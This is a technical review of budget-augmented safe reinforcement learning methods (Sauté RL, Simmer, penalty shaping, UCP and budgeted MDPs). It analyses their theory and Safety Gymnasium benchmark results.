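### Sauté RL and a limit that should never break

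Sootla and colleagues applied the idea to neural-network agents with Sauté RL, whose name stands for "safety augmented". They track the remaining budget, so their sign is the opposite of the stock's. Starting from z = b, the update is

z′ = (z − cost)/γ,

and a negative z means that the agent has overspent. The agent receives its ordinary reward while z is at least 0, and a penalty of −n in place of the reward at every step after that. Costs are never negative, so an overspent budget stays overspent. The penalty can therefore begin at the moment of the violation instead of at the end of the episode.

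The main theorem covers the case where the penalty for breaking the limit is infinite. If the best policy for this penalised problem has a finite value, it stays within the limit with probability one and has the best return of all policies that do. This is because a finite value rules out violations, and without violations the penalised objective is the same as the original one.

In practice, the penalty n must be finite. Sootla and colleagues prove that, for any finite n, the Bellman equation holds on the enlarged state and some optimal policy depends only on the state and the remaining budget. As n grows, the optimal values approach those of the infinite-penalty problem. The proof assumes bounded costs and a mild form of continuity in the environment.

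If n is finite, the agent may still gain by breaking the limit. Suppose a shortcut earns an extra reward of 10 and has a 1% chance of exceeding the budget with 20 steps left. If we ignore discounting and the ordinary reward the agent would lose, the expected penalty is 0.01 × 20n = 0.2n, so the shortcut is worth taking for any n below 50.

In tests on a double pendulum, increasing n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes with unusually high costs, but values of 10,000 and 100,000 brought some of them back. Sootla and colleagues attribute this to numerical problems, because the ordinary reward was only between 0 and 1 in size at each step. They add that the differences were small.

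Sauté RL changes the environment rather than the learning algorithm, so it can be used with standard methods. Sootla and colleagues combined it with PPO, TRPO, SAC and two methods that learn a model of the environment. On a pendulum task with a budget of 30, they tested policies from five training runs on 100 episodes each. With Sauté, PPO, TRPO and SAC stayed within the budget in every episode, while the Lagrangian versions and CPO sometimes exceeded it. But 500 safe episodes don't establish safety with probability one, because a method that exceeded the budget in 0.1% of episodes would still be fairly likely to produce them.

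In the more complex Safety Gym tasks, a few episodes exceeded the limit. The average return was also lower than that of CPO or TRPO with a multiplier. Most episodes had returns similar to those of the Lagrangian method, but in a few the agent gave up on the task to save its budget.

Without the remaining budget in its observations, but with the penalty still in place, the agent left much of its budget unused on the double pendulum and performed much worse. On the simpler pendulum, it did almost as well as before. Episodes there began from nearly the same position, so the remaining budget at a given moment was similar in every episode, and the agent gained little from observing it.

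Sootla and colleagues also tested whether a policy can handle a budget it wasn't trained on. They trained dedicated policies for budgets of 40, 60 and 80, then ran the policy for 60 with starting budgets of 40 and 80. It performed about as well as the dedicated policies, although some episodes exceeded the limit. Another policy, trained on budgets drawn uniformly from 5 to 100, kept to the limits better.

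The policy trained with a budget of 60 had encountered a remaining budget of 40 whenever it had spent 20, but it had never encountered one of 80. The policy trained on random budgets had an easier test, because 40 and 80 both lie well inside its training range. This test shows that one policy can interpolate between budgets, but not that it can extrapolate beyond the training range.

### Budgets that change during training

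Sauté RL does not prevent violations while the agent is still learning. In *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) address this with Simmer, which starts training with a strict budget and moves towards the intended one. They had noticed that agents with lower budgets usually had smaller bursts of cost during training, and suggest that such agents quickly learn to avoid the most dangerous actions.

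A fixed schedule can't react if the agent starts breaking its limit, so Simmer adjusts the budget after each round of training. One version uses a PI controller, which responds to the current gap between a reference budget and the observed cost, and to the sum of recent gaps. If the reference is 10 and the observed cost is 14, the current gap, multiplied by a weight of 0.5, lowers the next budget by 2. The controller also caps the size of each change.

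The other version treats choosing the budget as a small reinforcement-learning problem. A second learner can keep the current budget or move one place up or down a list of budgets. Its reward is highest for moving down when the cost is well above the current budget, and for moving up when the cost is well below it. Sootla and colleagues report that Simmer can make training safer, but they describe both versions as heuristics, and neither guarantees a safe training run.

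They also argue that agents often need to see the remaining budget even when the limit is on average cost. In their example, two acceptable paths through a hazardous area cross. A robot that switches paths at the crossing can break the limit, so it needs to know which path it arrived on. A robot that always takes the same action in the same state does need this information. But Altman showed that a randomised policy without memory can match any policy's average return and average cost when return and cost have the same discount factor. In that case, any benefit of seeing the budget under an average limit must come from easier training.

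### Penalties that grow with the overshoot

At a given step, Sauté RL gives the same penalty for an overshoot of 1 as for an overshoot of 100, so an agent that has exceeded its budget has no reason to limit further costs. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) makes the penalty depend on the cost. It adds the accumulated cost to the state and, in its basic version, subtracts λC from the episode's return if the episode's total cost C exceeds the limit.

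The basic penalty still jumps at the limit. With a limit of 25, a total cost of 25 brings no penalty, while a total of 26 brings a penalty of 26λ. Moghimi and Ávila Pires object that the agent's value estimates must reproduce this jump. Jiang and colleagues also give a version without it. When the total crosses the limit, the penalty for that step is λ times the part of the cost above the limit, and the penalty for each later step is λ times that step's cost. The total penalty is λ(C − b)₊, where C is the total cost and b is the limit, so a total of 26 brings a penalty of only λ.

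They prove that, for every λ > 0, the best policy for this penalty is also the best policy under some limit on expected excess. (They call this a CVaR constraint.) The limit can't be larger than

(R_free − R_safe)/λ,

where R_free is the best return without any constraint and R_safe is the best return of a policy that never exceeds b. The bound has a short proof. The penalised objective of the best policy is at least R_safe, because the safe policy pays no penalty. Its return is at most R_free, so its average penalty can't exceed the difference. If R_free is 40 and R_safe is 30, λ = 20 keeps the expected excess to at most 0.5.

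The theorem finds a limit for each λ, but a designer usually starts from the limit. Suppose again that a job earns 10 and costs 30, with b = 25. The penalised objective is (10 − 5λ)p, where p is the probability of doing the job. The agent always does the job when λ < 2, with an expected excess of 5, and never does it when λ > 2. A designer who allows an expected excess of 1 would need p = 0.2, but no λ makes p = 0.2 the only best choice.

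Changing the shape of the penalty gives other constraints. A fixed penalty for each episode that exceeds the limit corresponds to a chance constraint, and an infinite λ gives the almost-sure limit. During training, Jiang and colleagues start from a chosen λ and multiply it by 0.95 whenever the highest cost in recent episodes is within the limit, down to a set minimum. If the agent later exceeds the limit, λ stays the same, so the rule can make the agent less cautious but not more.

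The penalties are also combined with the task reward in a single signal, so an ordinary critic learns a mixture of the two. Moghimi and Ávila Pires point out that changing λ makes the critic's estimates out of date.

### When dynamic programming works on the larger state

Adding a stock doesn't guarantee that an agent can work backwards step by step. Ávila Pires and colleagues set out when it can, for objectives of the form

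E[f(z₀ + G₀)],

where G₀ is the total discounted reward or cost and f is the utility. The objective for a fixed λ has this form if the totals include both reward and cost. In an episode with a fixed maximum length and no discounting, dynamic programming can optimise any f. Xu and Mannor's result for probability targets fits this case.

Discounting adds a condition. Let Gₜ be the discounted total still to come at step t. Dividing the stock by γ at each step ensures that

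zₜ + Gₜ = γ⁻ᵗ(z₀ + G₀).

At step t, the agent therefore sees the final total relative to the budget, multiplied by γ⁻ᵗ. With γ = 0.9, this factor is about 2.9 after ten steps. The agent doesn't observe t, so it can't correct for the scaling, and f must rank options the same way at every scale.

Expected excess meets this condition because

max(γx, 0) = γ max(x, 0).

Rescaling an overshoot rescales the penalty by the same factor. If reward and cost share a discount factor, the return is rescaled by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same for every λ. A penalty that applies only to overshoots above 5 fails because, after ten steps, a true overshoot of 2 looks like 5.7 and would be wrongly penalized.

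When there is no maximum length, Ávila Pires and colleagues also require f to be Lipschitz, which means that f changes by at most a constant times the change in the total. For expected excess, the constant is 1. This condition is needed because dynamic programming covers only finitely many steps. Discounting makes the later steps' effect on the total very small, and the Lipschitz condition ensures that their effect on the objective is small too.

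A chance constraint uses an indicator, which is 1 if the total cost exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise. The ranking of options under the indicator is the same at every scale, because rescaling the difference between the total and the limit doesn't change whether it is positive. But the indicator isn't Lipschitz, because a tiny extra cost can change it from 0 to 1.

Ávila Pires and colleagues show how this can mislead an agent that maximises the probability of a total above 0. At each step the agent can wait, which earns 0, or collect a reward of 1 and finish. Collecting at any time gives a positive total, even if discounting has made it very small. Waiting one more step is therefore as good as collecting now, provided the agent collects later. An agent that breaks this tie in favour of waiting never collects. A deadline would remove the error, because the agent would have to collect at the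 last step.

| Utility f(x) | Same ranking at every scale | Lipschitz | Where dynamic programming provably works |
|---|---|---|---|
| x (average) | yes | yes | all three settings |
| max(x, 0) (expected excess) | yes | yes | all three settings |
| 1 if x > 0, otherwise 0 | yes | no | maximum length, with or without discounting |
| x² | yes | no | maximum length, with or without discounting |
| 1 if x > 5, otherwise 0 | no | no | maximum length, without discounting |

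The three settings are a maximum length without discounting, a maximum length with discounting, and endless episodes with discounting.

A chance constraint has a further problem when the agent also maximises a discounted return. Suppose λ = 8 and an action earns 10 but is certain to break the limit. At the first step, the action is worth 10 − 8 = 2. At step 50, with γ = 0.99, the reward is worth only 6.05 when discounted to the start of the episode, but the penalty is still 8. The agent should therefore take the action at the first step and refuse it at step 50, but it can't tell from the stock which step it has reached. Rescaling preserves the ranking given by the indicator alone, but not the ranking given by the combined objective.

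The agent could also track γᵗ. Bäuerle and Rieder used such a state in 2014, combining γᵗ with the accumulated discounted reward. Ávila Pires and colleagues suspect that this state removes the need for the scaling condition. They prove that the condition is necessary when the agent tracks the stock but not γᵗ, meaning that greedy choices fail in some environment for any f that violates it. They don't know whether the Lipschitz condition is necessary.

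Moghimi and Ávila Pires use the waiting example to criticise Sauté RL's almost-sure limit. The difficulty is with the indicator itself, which the penalty for a finite n only approximates. The example therefore doesn't contradict Sootla and colleagues' result for a finite n, where the penalty is an ordinary bounded reward applied at each step.

These conditions apply to the best policy for a given objective. They don't show that an algorithm will find the right λ for each starting stock, or that a neural network will learn the policy accurately.

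### What discounting does to the stock

The discounted stock makes this theory work but can become very large. Dividing by γ at each of 1,000 steps multiplies an early cost by γ⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 23,000 for γ = 0.99 and 2.7 for γ = 0.999. With γ = 0.99, an agent that starts with a budget of 25 and spends nothing ends with a stock of about −580,000. A neural network would have to respond sensibly both to numbers of this size and to a difference of 1 near the start.

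The discounted stock also tracks the wrong quantity for a benchmark that sums costs without discounting. Suppose each unsafe step costs 1 and γ = 0.99. An agent that is safe for the first 138 steps and unsafe for the remaining 862 has a discounted cost of just under 25, so it meets a discounted limit of 25 even though its undiscounted cost is 862.

An undiscounted stock avoids both problems, and Sootla and colleagues used one in their experiments with Sauté RL. It suits their method because the penalty depends only on whether the budget has already run out. It is harder to justify for an agent that adds its stock to a discounted estimate of future cost. Suppose the agent has 5 left in its budget and expects ten unsafe steps, each costing 1, starting 100 steps from now. With γ = 0.99, their discounted cost is only about 3.5, so the plan appears to fit the budget but will overspend it by 5.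 The agent will detect the overspend as the unsafe steps approach, but by then it may have no safe alternative. Moghimi and Ávila Pires nevertheless chose an undiscounted stock because it worked better in practice.

### How fast an agent can learn with a stock

The stock adds many states, but it changes by simple arithmetic that the agent doesn't have to learn, so only the original environment's transitions are unknown. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) uses an accumulated-cost variable of this kind to study how much data an algorithm needs to minimise static risk measures.

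*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) applies the idea to tasks that continue without episodes, such as controlling a wireless transmitter, with a limit on the long-run average cost. The extra variable starts at 0. Each step adds its cost and subtracts the average cost allowed per step, so a positive value means the agent has exceeded its allowance so far.

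They replace the reward r with

r + Φ(z) − Φ(z′),

where z and z′ are the values of the variable before and after the step. The function Φ is zero when z is negative, rises slowly at first when z is positive, and then grows in a straight line. Raising a positive z therefore incurs a penalty, and lowering it earns a bonus. When we add up the rewards, the intermediate values of Φ cancel, leaving the total reward minus Φ at the final value. Because Φ eventually becomes a straight line, the penalty for a single step stays bounded however large the violation grows.

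This design replaces the Lagrange multiplier. A multiplier changes the reward function during training, so the values the agent is learning keep changing too. Here the penalty still depends on past violations, but the reward function on the enlarged state stays fixed.

Yu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, both the lost reward and the accumulated violation grow no faster than √T over T steps, apart from logarithmic factors. This rate is the best possible. Earlier algorithms for this setting either had a growth rate of at least T^(2/3) or required calculations with no known efficient method. After a million steps, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000, though constants could change the comparison.

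The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, known rewards and costs, and a known margin by which some policy stays under the limit. Computation also grows quickly. With 10 states, 2 actions and 10,000 steps, the bound on the number of operations is about 2 × 10¹², ignoring constant factors. The constraint is on average cost, so low costs in one period can offset violations in another. The proof does not cover risk constraints or a budget that the user chooses at the start.

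## Utility-constrained policies: the algorithm and its results

Utility-constrained policies (UCP) keep the stock but replace the hand-built penalties of Sauté RL and its successors with a constraint on expected excess. Moghimi and Ávila Pires introduced the method in June 2026 as a practical algorithm for the utility-constrained MDP. In the revised paper they thank the reviewers and programme committee of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, which suggests that the conference accepted the paper, though they don't say so.

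### How the agent learns

Like WCSAC and ORAC, UCP is based on SAC. Each training episode starts with a budget drawn at random from the whole numbers 0 to 30. The policy receives the undiscounted stock alongside its usual observations.

The agent stores its most recent million steps, each with its episode's starting budget. During training it repeatedly draws 256 stored steps and uses them to update three critics, one for future cost and two for future reward. Each critic learns 100 quantiles by quantile regression, up to the 0.995 quantile. To update the reward critics, the algorithm uses whichever predicts the lower average. An agent that looks for actions with high predicted returns tends to find ones that its critic overestimates, and using the lower prediction counteracts this. The single cost critic has no such safeguard, although the agent presumably also finds actions whose cost that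 critic underestimates.

The policy then shifts towards actions with a higher value of

average of R̂ − λ · average of (z + Ĉ)₊,

where z is the current stock and R̂ and Ĉ range over the predicted quantiles of future reward and cost. Suppose the stock is −10 and the agent has two actions with equal rewards. The critic (with four quantiles, for simplicity) predicts future costs of 0, 5, 12 and 30 for the first action and 12 throughout for the second. The first action has the lower average cost, 11.75 compared with 12. But its average excess is (0 + 0 + 2 + 20)/4 = 5.5, while the second action's is 2, so UCP prefers the second. With 30 left in the budget and the same predictions, neither action has any excess, and the agent would choose between them on reward alone.

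The algorithm divides this expression by 1 + λ so that a high λ doesn't make the updates too large. At λ = 9, for example, reward has a weight of 0.1 and excess a weight of 0.9.

UCP keeps a separate multiplier λ for each of the 31 starting budgets. If an episode that started with a budget of 20 incurs a cost of 26, the excess of 6 raises the multiplier for that budget and leaves the others unchanged. An episode with no excess lowers its multiplier slightly, because the algorithm first subtracts a tolerance of one millionth from the excess. λ is used only in the policy update, so the critics for reward and cost can keep predicting the same quantities while λ changes.

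### Where the implementation departs from the theory

Ávila Pires and colleagues proved that dynamic programming can optimise this objective for a fixed multiplier, but their proof requires a discounted stock. UCP instead adds an undiscounted stock to a discounted prediction.

In the Navigation tasks γ is 0.999, so a cost of 1 at each of 1,000 steps counts as

(1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰)/(1 − 0.999) ≈ 632.

At the start of an episode with a budget of 25, an agent can therefore plan a total of 39.5, spread evenly over the episode, and its critic will predict no excess. After 500 steps it has used 19.8 and the critic predicts another 15.6, so the expected total now exceeds the budget by about 10. The agent still has half the episode to slow its use of the budget. The error is larger in the Velocity tasks, where γ is 0.99 (0.995 for the swimmer) and the same 1,000 unsafe steps count as only 100.

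The multiplier could compensate if it were updated using the undiscounted cost of finished episodes, because it would then rise when episodes kept exceeding the limit, even if the critic's estimates did not show the excess. The pseudocode uses the term "episodic cost return" for the quantity in this update, which could mean either a discounted or an undiscounted sum.

The mismatch also gives the agent a reason to use its budget early. An unsafe step uses the same amount of budget whenever it happens, but its reward counts for less the later it comes. In the Velocity tasks, the trained robots ran at unsafe speeds at first and then slowed down. Moghimi and Ávila Pires suspect that this change of pace makes the robots unstable and lowers their return. The ant's average return was about 3,290 at a budget of 0 and 3,089 at 25, though the margins of error overlap. A fast start might still be the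 right choice for an agent that maximises discounted return, even if it lowers the undiscounted return that the benchmark reports.

They defend the undiscounted stock with an experiment in which a variant with a discounted stock did much worse overall, particularly in the Velocity tasks. At a budget of 25, the variant's average cost was 253 for the hopper and 274 for the two-legged walker. Part of this gap exists because discounting loosens the limit. With γ = 0.99, a discounted cost of 25 allows 250 evenly spread unsafe steps in 1,000, so these agents may have done roughly what their constraint permitted.

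In the Navigation tasks, where γ is closer to 1, the discounted variant was more competitive. At a budget of 25, it stayed within the benchmark's limit and had a higher average return than UCP in four of the sixteen tasks. But at a budget of 0 on CarGoal1, its return was only 1.0, compared with UCP's 26.2. In the Circle tasks, its average cost was between 84 and 90. When γ is 0.999, a discounted cost of 25 corresponds to an undiscounted cost of at most 68, so the variant must have exceeded its own discounted limit as well as the benchmark's.

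The multipliers introduce another gap, because the algorithm sets each agent's multiplier by its starting budget, while the policy observes only the budget that remains. An agent with 10 left may have started with 10 or with 25, so the policy has to learn from a mixture of both multipliers. This should matter little if both are high enough to deter any overshoot, which is roughly what the tiny tolerance requires.

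Moghimi and Ávila Pires list the lack of theoretical analysis as a key limitation. They ask whether there is a principled reason to leave the stock undiscounted, and what guarantees this kind of Lagrangian method could have.

### Results against seven earlier methods

The tests cover 22 tasks in Safety Gymnasium. Six are Velocity tasks, and the other sixteen combine four Navigation activities (Goal, Button, Push and Circle) with two robots and two levels of difficulty. Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained each method five times on each task and tested every trained agent for 1,000 episodes. Training lasted three million steps for the Navigation tasks and the humanoid Velocity task, and one million for the other Velocity tasks.

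The seven baselines come from OmniSafe, a public library of safe reinforcement-learning code. Three combine PPO with one of the following: a Lagrange multiplier, Sauté RL, or early termination, which ends an episode once its cost exceeds the limit. The library's documentation, *On-Policy Algorithms*, cites the papers that proposed the last two methods. The other four baselines add an ordinary or a PID-controlled multiplier to SAC or to TD3, another algorithm that learns from stored experience.

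The table compares UCP with the best baseline whose average cost was at most 25.

| Task | UCP: return | UCP: cost | Best baseline | Its return | Its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,593 | 3.6 | PPO, Sauté | 1,656 | 17.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,045 | 14.9 | PPO, multiplier | 3,024 | 17.3 |
| PointGoal1 | 25.4 | 12.0 | SAC, multiplier | 16.5 | 24.2 |
| PointCircle2 | 43.1 | 5.0 | SAC, multiplier | 42.3 | 24.2 |
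| CarGoal1 | 33.3 | 11.0 | PPO, early termination | 18.7 | 18.4 |
| CarButton1 | 6.4 | 15.4 | SAC, PID | 1.3 | 20.0 |
| CarPush1 | 11.3 | 9.4 | SAC, PID | 1.0 | 16.4 |

Moghimi and Ávila Pires claim that UCP matches or beats every baseline in the Velocity tasks and beats them all "by a large margin" in the Navigation tasks. For the first claim, they count overlapping margins of error as a match, including for the hopper, where Sauté RL had the higher average. The claim also relies on choosing UCP's best budget for each Velocity task after training, while the baselines all had a limit of 25. The second claim is clearly true of most Goal and Push tasks, but in PointCircle2 the margin is only 2%.

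Early termination did better than its pass/fail results suggest. It failed five Navigation tasks by less than 1, with average costs between 25.2 and 25.9. If each unsafe step costs 1, the method stops an episode when the total reaches 26, so an average of 25.9 means nearly every episode ended this way. With its limit set at 24, it would probably have passed these tasks. UCP still had the higher return in all five, though only by 4.7 to 4.2 in CarButton2.

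UCP's return of 33.3 on CarGoal1 also exceeds 29.08, the best earlier result that Moghimi and Ávila Pires found for a method that met the limit. That result came from RCEPETS, which plans with a learned model of the environment. Moghimi and Ávila Pires left the benchmark's settings unchanged. Several other papers, including the one that introduced ORAC, changed the simulation's time step or switched off the random layouts, so their results are not comparable.

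The baselines seem to have been set up properly, since their low returns in the Button and Push tasks agree with the results that Ji and colleagues had published. Moghimi and Ávila Pires also retrained Sauté RL with a budget of 5 to check whether a stricter budget would help. On CarGoal1 its return fell from 9.6 to 3.7, and its average cost of 11.2 was still more than twice the new budget. Its average cost exceeded that budget in all sixteen Navigation tasks, although the method aims to stay within its budget in every episode.

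### What the risk-sensitive constraint changes

The baselines differ from UCP in too many ways to show what the constraint itself contributes. UCP-Mean is a better comparison because it has the same critics, stock and random budgets but limits the average cost. The table also includes UCP-NA, the plain Lagrangian agent described earlier, which also limits the average cost but has no stock and needs separate training for each limit. All three agents had a budget of 25 on CarGoal1.

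| Agent | Return | Average cost | Episodes over 25 | Average cost of those episodes | Expected excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCP | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 | 0.6 |
| UCP-Mean | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 | 7.6 |
| UCP-NA | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 | 6.7 |

The last column gives the expected excess, which is the share of episodes with a cost above 25 multiplied by their average overshoot. The risk-sensitive constraint reduced the expected excess by more than 90% and the return by only 2%. The average cost of the worst 10% of episodes is at most 31 for UCP and at least 46 for UCP-Mean.

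However, UCP did not meet its own constraint. An expected excess of 0.6 is 600,000 times the tolerance of one millionth, so the multiplier should still have been rising when training ended, unless it had reached the algorithm's cap. When Moghimi and Ávila Pires say that UCP satisfies its budget, they mean that its average cost is below the budget. On CarGoal2, UCP's cost exceeded 25 in 20.5% of episodes and averaged 45.8 in those episodes, for an expected excess of 4.3. Across all the Navigation tasks, UCP went over budget in 0.2% to 20.5% of episodes, and it did so less often than UCP-Mean on every task.

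UCP's caution also reduced its return more in some other tasks than in CarGoal1. In the four Button tasks, its return was 25% to 37% lower than UCP-Mean's, but part of UCP-Mean's advantage came from breaking the average limit in all four. UCP-Mean broke the limit in twelve of the sixteen Navigation tasks, with an average cost as high as 83.9 in CarCircle2, while UCP's average cost never exceeded 17.2.

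The comparison is less one-sided in the Velocity tasks. The half-cheetah had nearly the same return with both agents, but UCP exceeded the budget of 25 in 19.2% of episodes and UCP-Mean never did. UCP's overshoots averaged 2, so its expected excess was about 0.4 per episode. The ant exceeded the budget slightly more often with UCP than with UCP-Mean (39.5% of episodes compared with 37.1%), but its average overshoot was smaller (2.6 compared with 5.6). A designer who wants to exceed the limit as rarely as possible would choose UCP-Mean in both tasks, but one who cares more about the size of the overshoot would still prefer UCP for the ant.

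Results at a budget of 0 need a different explanation, because the two constraints are identical there. Cost is never negative, so all of it counts as excess. Agents trained only for a budget of 0 performed similarly on CarGoal1, with a return of 9.6 under the risk-sensitive constraint and 7.5 under the average one, well within the margins of error. But when the agents trained on all 31 budgets, UCP had a return of 26.2 and an average cost of 1.5 at a budget of 0, while UCP-Mean had a return of 4.5 and an average cost of 6.5.

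Moghimi and Ávila Pires take UCP's strong results at this budget as evidence for the risk-sensitive utility. Both agents had the same objective in these episodes, so the utility can't have helped directly. In episodes with larger budgets, UCP must have learned something useful that UCP-Mean did not.

One possible reason is that the two agents use the stock differently. Under an average limit, past cost doesn't affect the best action for a given λ. The stock can therefore only help UCP-Mean guess which of the 31 values of λ applies, and the guess gets worse as an episode goes on. The stock is more useful to UCP because it measures how close the agent is to the point where costs begin to count. An agent that has learned to do its task carefully with little budget left can use the same behaviour in an episode that starts with no budget.

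### How a plain Lagrangian agent compares

UCP-NA beats UCP on CarGoal1 under Safety Gymnasium's usual average-cost rule, with a return of 36.7 compared with 33.3. Its average cost is 19.2 with a margin of error of 5.8, which extends exactly to the limit of 25, so a cautious reader might not count it as a clear pass. But Moghimi and Ávila Pires also trained UCP-NA with a limit of 5, and that version beats UCP on both measures, with a return of 35.5 and an average cost of 5.6, about half of UCP's 11.0.

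The same thing happens in other tasks. UCP-NA trained with a limit of 15 had an average cost below 25 in all sixteen Navigation tasks, and in ten of them its return was higher than that of UCP with a budget of 25. The difference was large in some tasks, such as PointPush2 (13.4 compared with 6.3) and CarPush2 (9.2 compared with 5.3). Some of UCP-NA's costs varied a lot between training runs. If we require the cost's whole margin of error to lie below 25, and choose the best of UCP-NA's four training limits for each task, UCP-NA still has the higher return in seven tasks.

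This is consistent with the claim that UCP outperforms existing baselines, because UCP-NA is new and so isn't one of them. But it shows that UCP's lead over those baselines on average-cost tests doesn't come from the stock or the risk-sensitive constraint. UCP-NA is close to SAC with a multiplier, yet on CarGoal1 the library's version of that method had a return of only 15.4 and an average cost of 31.7. Moghimi and Ávila Pires included UCP-NA to show how much of the improvement comes from standard techniques.

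Ten-step returns are one of these techniques. An ordinary critic compares its prediction with the outcome of one step plus its prediction for the next state, so a collision takes about 100 updates to affect the prediction for a state 100 steps earlier. In the Navigation tasks, UCP and its variants use the outcomes of ten steps at a time, which reduces this to about ten updates. The baselines didn't use ten-step returns because the library doesn't support them.

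The distributional critics may also help. UCP needs them to calculate expected excess, but UCP-NA uses only the average of each critic's quantiles. Any benefit to UCP-NA must therefore come from more accurate learning rather than from information about the tail. No experiment removed only the distributional critics or only the ten-step returns, so we can't say how much each contributes.

Tuning probably explains less of the difference. Moghimi and Ávila Pires searched the same nine combinations of discount factor and critic learning rate for UCP and the baselines, and the library's default settings generally worked best for the baselines. They also normalised costs for the SAC and TD3 baselines in the Push and Button tasks, where they found that it helped.

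Adding a stock made little difference to an agent with an average limit, as Altman's result predicts. On CarGoal1 with a limit of 25, a version of UCP-NA with a stock had a return of 36.8 and a cost of 21.1, compared with 36.7 and 19.2 without one.

The average-cost ranking leaves out two advantages of UCP. Its runs were more consistent, with a margin of error for the cost of 1.9 on CarGoal1 and 0.6 on PointGoal1, compared with 5.8 and 20.7 for UCP-NA. At a budget of 25, its overshoots were also rarer and smaller. This second comparison is incomplete because a designer who dislikes overshoots could also use an average limit of 5. Moghimi and Ávila Pires don't report how often the agent with that limit exceeded 25. Its average cost was 5.6, so it exceeded 25 in at most 22% of episodes, and the true figure could be higher or lower than UCP's 9.4%.

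### Separate limits for different kinds of harm

The benchmark combines several kinds of cost into one number. In CarGoal2, a car can enter hazardous areas, touch vases or set them moving, and a single limit lets it offset more of one kind of harm with less of another. Moghimi and Ávila Pires therefore trained a version with a separate stock, cost critic and multiplier for each kind. They drew each starting budget independently from 0 to 30 and trained for the same three million steps.

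The table shows some of the thirteen budget combinations tested on CarGoal2. The separate costs add up to slightly more than the total, presumably because the benchmark counts a step with two kinds of cost only once.

| Budgets: hazards, vase contact, vase movement | Return | Total cost | Hazards | Vase contact | Vase movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | −0.33 | 4.30 | 2.66 | 0.34 | 1.67 |
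| 5, 5, 5 | 5.24 | 2.82 | 1.42 | 0.22 | 1.41 |
| 25, 0, 0 | 2.36 | 7.40 | 5.89 | 0.29 | 1.52 |
| 0, 0, 25 | 6.58 | 7.53 | 2.36 | 0.87 | 5.16 |
| 25, 0, 25 | 13.30 | 19.25 | 12.57 | 0.98 | 6.76 |
| 15, 15, 15 | 14.15 | 12.45 | 6.55 | 0.82 | 5.92 |
| 25, 25, 25 | 16.36 | 27.85 | 13.72 | 2.19 | 14.25 |

Each budget mostly controls its own cost. Raising only the hazard budget to 25 more than doubled the hazard cost and left the vase costs almost unchanged. Raising only the vase-movement budget tripled the vase-movement cost. Return rose by 2.7 with the higher hazard budget alone and by 6.9 with the higher vase-movement budget alone, but by 13.6 with both. This is likely because the direct route to a goal often passes both hazards and vases, so a strict limit on either one still forces a detour.

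Separate limits can also improve the overall result. With all three budgets at 15, the agent had a return of 14.15 at a total cost of 12.45, while ordinary UCP had a return of 12.5 at a cost of 17.2. In CarButton2, the corresponding agent had a return of 5.64, compared with 4.7 for UCP, at a slightly higher total cost. In CarPush2, it had about the same return as UCP and a total cost of 9.4 instead of 12.4. Separate budgets are harder to set than one total. In CarGoal2, for example, three budgets of 25 pushed the total cost over the benchmark's limit.

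The agent performed worst at the lowest setting. A hazard budget of zero allows no time in hazardous areas, but the agent averaged a hazard cost of 2.66 and also failed to do its task. Raising every budget to 5 increased the return to 5.24 and lowered all three average costs, although the margins of error for the costs overlap. A user who chose zero for safety would probably have been better off with 5.

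Part of the problem may be a lack of practice. Training lasts three million steps, or about 3,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, but three budgets with 31 possible values each can be combined in 29,791 ways, so in most training runs the agent would never have started an episode with all three budgets at zero. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because ordinary UCP starts about one episode in 31 with a budget of zero and still had an average cost of 3.1 and a return of 3.5 on this task.

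## One policy for many average-cost limits, trained by interaction

UCP subtracts each cost from the budget when it occurs. This works for a limit on the total cost of every episode, but the budget must be updated differently for a limit on average cost. The average is taken over all the outcomes an episode could have, so an agent may exceed the limit after some outcomes if its costs would be low enough after others.

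Suppose an agent may spend at most 12 per episode on average. Its first action costs 2 and leads to state A or state B with equal probability. In either state, it can make one purchase for 20 or end the episode. The purchase earns 40 in A and 10 in B.

A stock leaves the agent with 10 in both states. If the limit is strict, the agent can't make either purchase. If it treats the 10 as an average budget for the rest of the episode, it can buy with probability 0.5 in each state. The best plan assigns 20 to A and nothing to B, for an average total of 2 + 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 12.

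| Rule | Budget in A | Budget in B | Average return | Average cost | Episodes over 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock with a strict limit | 10 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 0% |
| Stock treated as an average budget | 10 | 10 | 12.5 | 12 | 50% |
| Budget divided between the states | 20 | 0 | 20 | 12 | 50% |

The best plan gives A twice what the agent has left, and half of its episodes cost 22.

Planning for the average cost is a mistake when the limit is strict. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (2020) gives an example in which an episode ends once its cost exceeds a budget of 0.5. One action always costs 0.5 and earns 0.5. Another costs 0.5 on average and earns 0.4, and an algorithm that checks only the expected cost chooses it.

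### Dividing a budget among the next states

Budgeted MDPs, which Boutilier and Lu introduced in *Budget Allocation using Weakly Coupled, Constrained Markov Decision Processes* in 2016, solve a CMDP for every budget at once. Their application was online advertising, where a company spreads money over many customers and cares about the total. With t steps left, the best return from state s with budget b is

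V_t(s, b) = max { r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′)V_{t−1}(s′, b_{s′}) }, subject to c(s, a) + Σ p(s′)b_{s′} ≤ b.

The maximum is over the action a and the budgets b_{s′} of all possible next states. The probability p(s′) of each next state depends on s and a.

The algorithm can find the best division greedily, by giving budget first to whichever next state earns the most per unit. This works because the agent can randomise between two budgets, so each extra unit of budget in a state is worth at most as much as the one before. In the example, A earns 2 per unit and B earns 0.5. With a starting budget of 15 instead of 12, A would still get 20 and B would get 6, enough to buy with probability 0.3.

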